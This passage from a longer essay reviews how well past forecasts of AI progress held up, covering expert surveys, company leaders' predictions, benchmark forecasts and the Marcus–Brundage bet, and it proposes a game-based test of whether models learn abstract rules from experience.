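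Another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, did worse. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those forecasts put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They had expected experts to do badly, because people learn good judgment from quick, clear feedback, and a forecaster of human-level AI gets none for decades. They also distinguished progress through steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous predictions and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment.

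The 2012 results are a good reason to distrust intuitions about dates, but they don't show that current forecasts are too early. Few long forecasts could have failed by 2012, because most of their predicted dates had not arrived. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and one series of interviews. A forecast made in 2012 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away would put it between 2028 and 2037, which is when many people now expect it.

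In the surveys of published AI researchers, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. If researchers had always forecast it to be twenty years away, the date would have moved one year later every year.

### Recent misses by company leaders

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) correctly predicted, with high confidence, that there would be no AGI that year. Musk then said that AI smarter than any human at anything might come in 2025 or, if not, in 2026 "for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, leading models still misread pictures that people find easy.

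Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this false in the sense that mattered. Anthropic later reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The forecast thus came true about a year late for one unusually keen user of AI, a much smaller error than Simon's.

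Several executives also expected AI agents to transform office work in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes how ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Taylor found that most of the collected forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, but warned of a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. The collection also includes an underestimate by Taylor, who doubted in 2023 that models would soon solve certain word puzzles that are easy for people, and was proved wrong by reasoning models.

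Some forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Each edition grades the previous year's predictions, and this one counted two of ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the new prediction wrong.

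### Experts who expected too little

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a paper the institute released in September 2025, which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

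LEAP's panelists made a similar mistake soon afterwards. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, which makes the miss a little less dramatic. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

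Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on long AI timelines, offering even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists a score above 90% on MATH among the milestones. Barnett later conceded that his timelines had been too long.

Forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. In spring 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Even at the slowest of METR's growth rates, the horizon would then pass 3.4 hours within a month and reach about seven hours by the end of December.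 The final size of the error is uncertain because the best models have become too capable for METR's original tasks.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had used a proof of the hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

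A forecast of 60% for something that happens is not a bad one, but the timing suggests that the experts were too cautious. If they thought a solution equally likely in every year, the annual chance $q$ satisfies

$$1 - (1-q)^{15.4} = 0.6$$

since about 15.4 years remained when they answered. This makes $q$ about 6%, and the chance of a solution by November 2026 about 7%. For someone who gave 30% by 2040, it would be 3%. Most experts probably thought later years more likely than earlier ones, which would make both figures lower still.

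François Chollet, one of the designers of ARC-AGI-3, expected the test to last about a year, but Astra nearly saturated it after about six months. In the standard harness, though, the best score in December was 81.2%, so his forecast may turn out to be roughly right by that measure.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her predictions, and models had already achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress in practical organizing was no faster than she had expected. It was unclear whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and planning a wedding was still well beyond agents' abilities.

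### Right about benchmarks, wrong about the world

A similar split appeared in forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed 421 volunteers' predictions of how AI would develop that year.

| What they predicted | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
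| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were accurate, though some were easier to make than they look. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project.

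The forecasters did worse on AI's effects. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. They expected three times as much public concern as there was, but only about half as much revenue. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave a slightly outdated figure, but mainly because many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

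These errors don't all point the same way. Customers spent much more on AI than even this enthusiastic group expected, in the same year that office agents fell short of their makers' promises. It is therefore too simple to say that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

A forecast for a single year can't show much about human-level AI. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a longer-term bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage). They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. These odds are fair for someone who thinks AI has a 91% chance of doing eight of the tasks by then.

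A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The table gives a rough assessment for late 2026.

| Task | Can AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarize it without spoilers | Unclear, since leading models still make basic visual errors |
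| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Possibly, with careful checking against sources |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Yes for simple grid games, unclear for most others |
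| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably, because software can look up every case cited |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Probably not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | No |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Disputable |
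| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably |

Models still often invent facts when they answer from memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% in late October, so the problem varies greatly between models. An obituary writer can check each claim, which makes the task easier than answering from memory.

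The video-game task is the closest to rule learning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would satisfy much of it, but "almost any new video game" also covers long commercial games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over months, and Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June. Both games are old, and people have written many guides to them. On the new Slay the Spire 2, agents with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

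Whether AI can do the programming task depends on how "reliably" is defined. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years, if the results were easy to check. At 90% reliability, it predicted tasks that take people only hours or days. Bug-free code is an even higher standard. If bugs occur at random, a 10,000-line program has a 90% chance of containing none only if the average rate is about one bug per 95,000 lines.

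For the last task, Marcus and Brundage later agreed on a test in which the AI must correctly convert all 20 papers. The papers may rely only on mathematics that is already in computer-readable libraries, or nearly so. By August, AI had answered more than a dozen open questions with results that proof-checking software confirmed, so converting proofs that people have already written seems achievable.

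For Brundage to win, AI must pass at least one of the three tasks about books, screenplays and discoveries, because the other seven are not enough. In August, Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor. The discovery task looks more promising after the year's mathematical results, but a mathematician took part in the Riemann proof, and the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. Even if they accepted the discovery task as passed, AI would still need to pass all seven tasks outside this group of three.

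If AI had an independent 80% chance of passing each of those eight tasks, it would have only a 17% chance of passing all of them. Forecasters happened to give Brundage the same 17% chance in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The tasks are not really independent, since one better model would help with several of them, so the true chance could be higher. Marcus remains the favorite with about a year to go.

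Marcus's short-term forecasts have been good so far. He predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor agreed that none had. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* (Marcus), he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, though he graded them himself. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. That is a much weaker claim than that human-level AI will not arrive within ten years, and being right about it would hardly distinguish him from someone who expects AGI in 2030.

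### Why benchmark forecasts say little about dates

The volunteers who predicted the 2025 benchmarks so well had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project remarked that this would "naively" suggest the world is on track for 2030. The inference fails because a forecast date depends on beliefs about both how fast scores will rise and how much a given score matters.

Two forecasters might both expect models to saturate a benchmark in 2027 but disagree about whether human-level AI will follow within three years or take twenty. If the models do saturate it that year, the two were equally accurate, and the result gives no reason to prefer either date for human-level AI. Epoch AI describes Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as disagreeing in much this way.

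Benchmarks consist mostly of clean tasks, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

Forecasts of messy work would therefore be more informative. One of Dwarkesh Patel's forecasts is a good model because anyone could tell whether it had come true. His median date is 2028 for AI that can do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding missing receipts and emailing people who owe him invoices.

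An error in the assumed rate of progress also shifts distant dates more than near ones. If progress is 40% faster than a forecaster assumes, something expected in one year arrives about three and a half months early, while something expected in ten years arrives almost three years early.

### A forecast that would test the objection

None of these forecasts directly tests the claim that AI cannot learn abstract rules from limited experience. Only one of the ten tasks in the bet requires AI to learn something new on the spot. Brundage could win even if AI failed that task, and Marcus could win because AI failed at others, such as writing good screenplays.

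Epoch AI launched EBR-bench in July 2026 to test whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience. EBR-bench predates Astra, so newer models may do better.

A forecast could build on this idea by using ten games that designers invent after a model's training has ended and that are unlike those in any published test. The model plays each game twenty times in separate sessions, carrying over only the notes it writes. The designers then change the pieces, names and board but keep the underlying rules. The forecast comes true if, in at least eight of the ten games, the model improves as much as the median person with the same practice and keeps as much of that improvement after the change.

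The invented games would make memorized answers useless, and the separate sessions would test whether the model keeps what it learns. The final change, like new syllables in an ABA pattern, would show whether the model had learned the rules or only which pieces go with which moves. The test would measure improvement rather than skill, as Continual Learning Bench does.

Both sides would have to commit to probabilities in advance. Suppose supporters of the objection give a 10% chance of success by the end of 2028, and opponents give 80%. Someone who initially thought both sides equally likely to be right should then put the probability that the opponents are right at 89% after a success and 18% after a failure.

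A failure in 2028 would support premise 2, that current systems cannot learn such rules, but not premise 3, that the remedy is more than a decade away. To test premise 3, forecasters should also give probabilities for 2032 and 2036.
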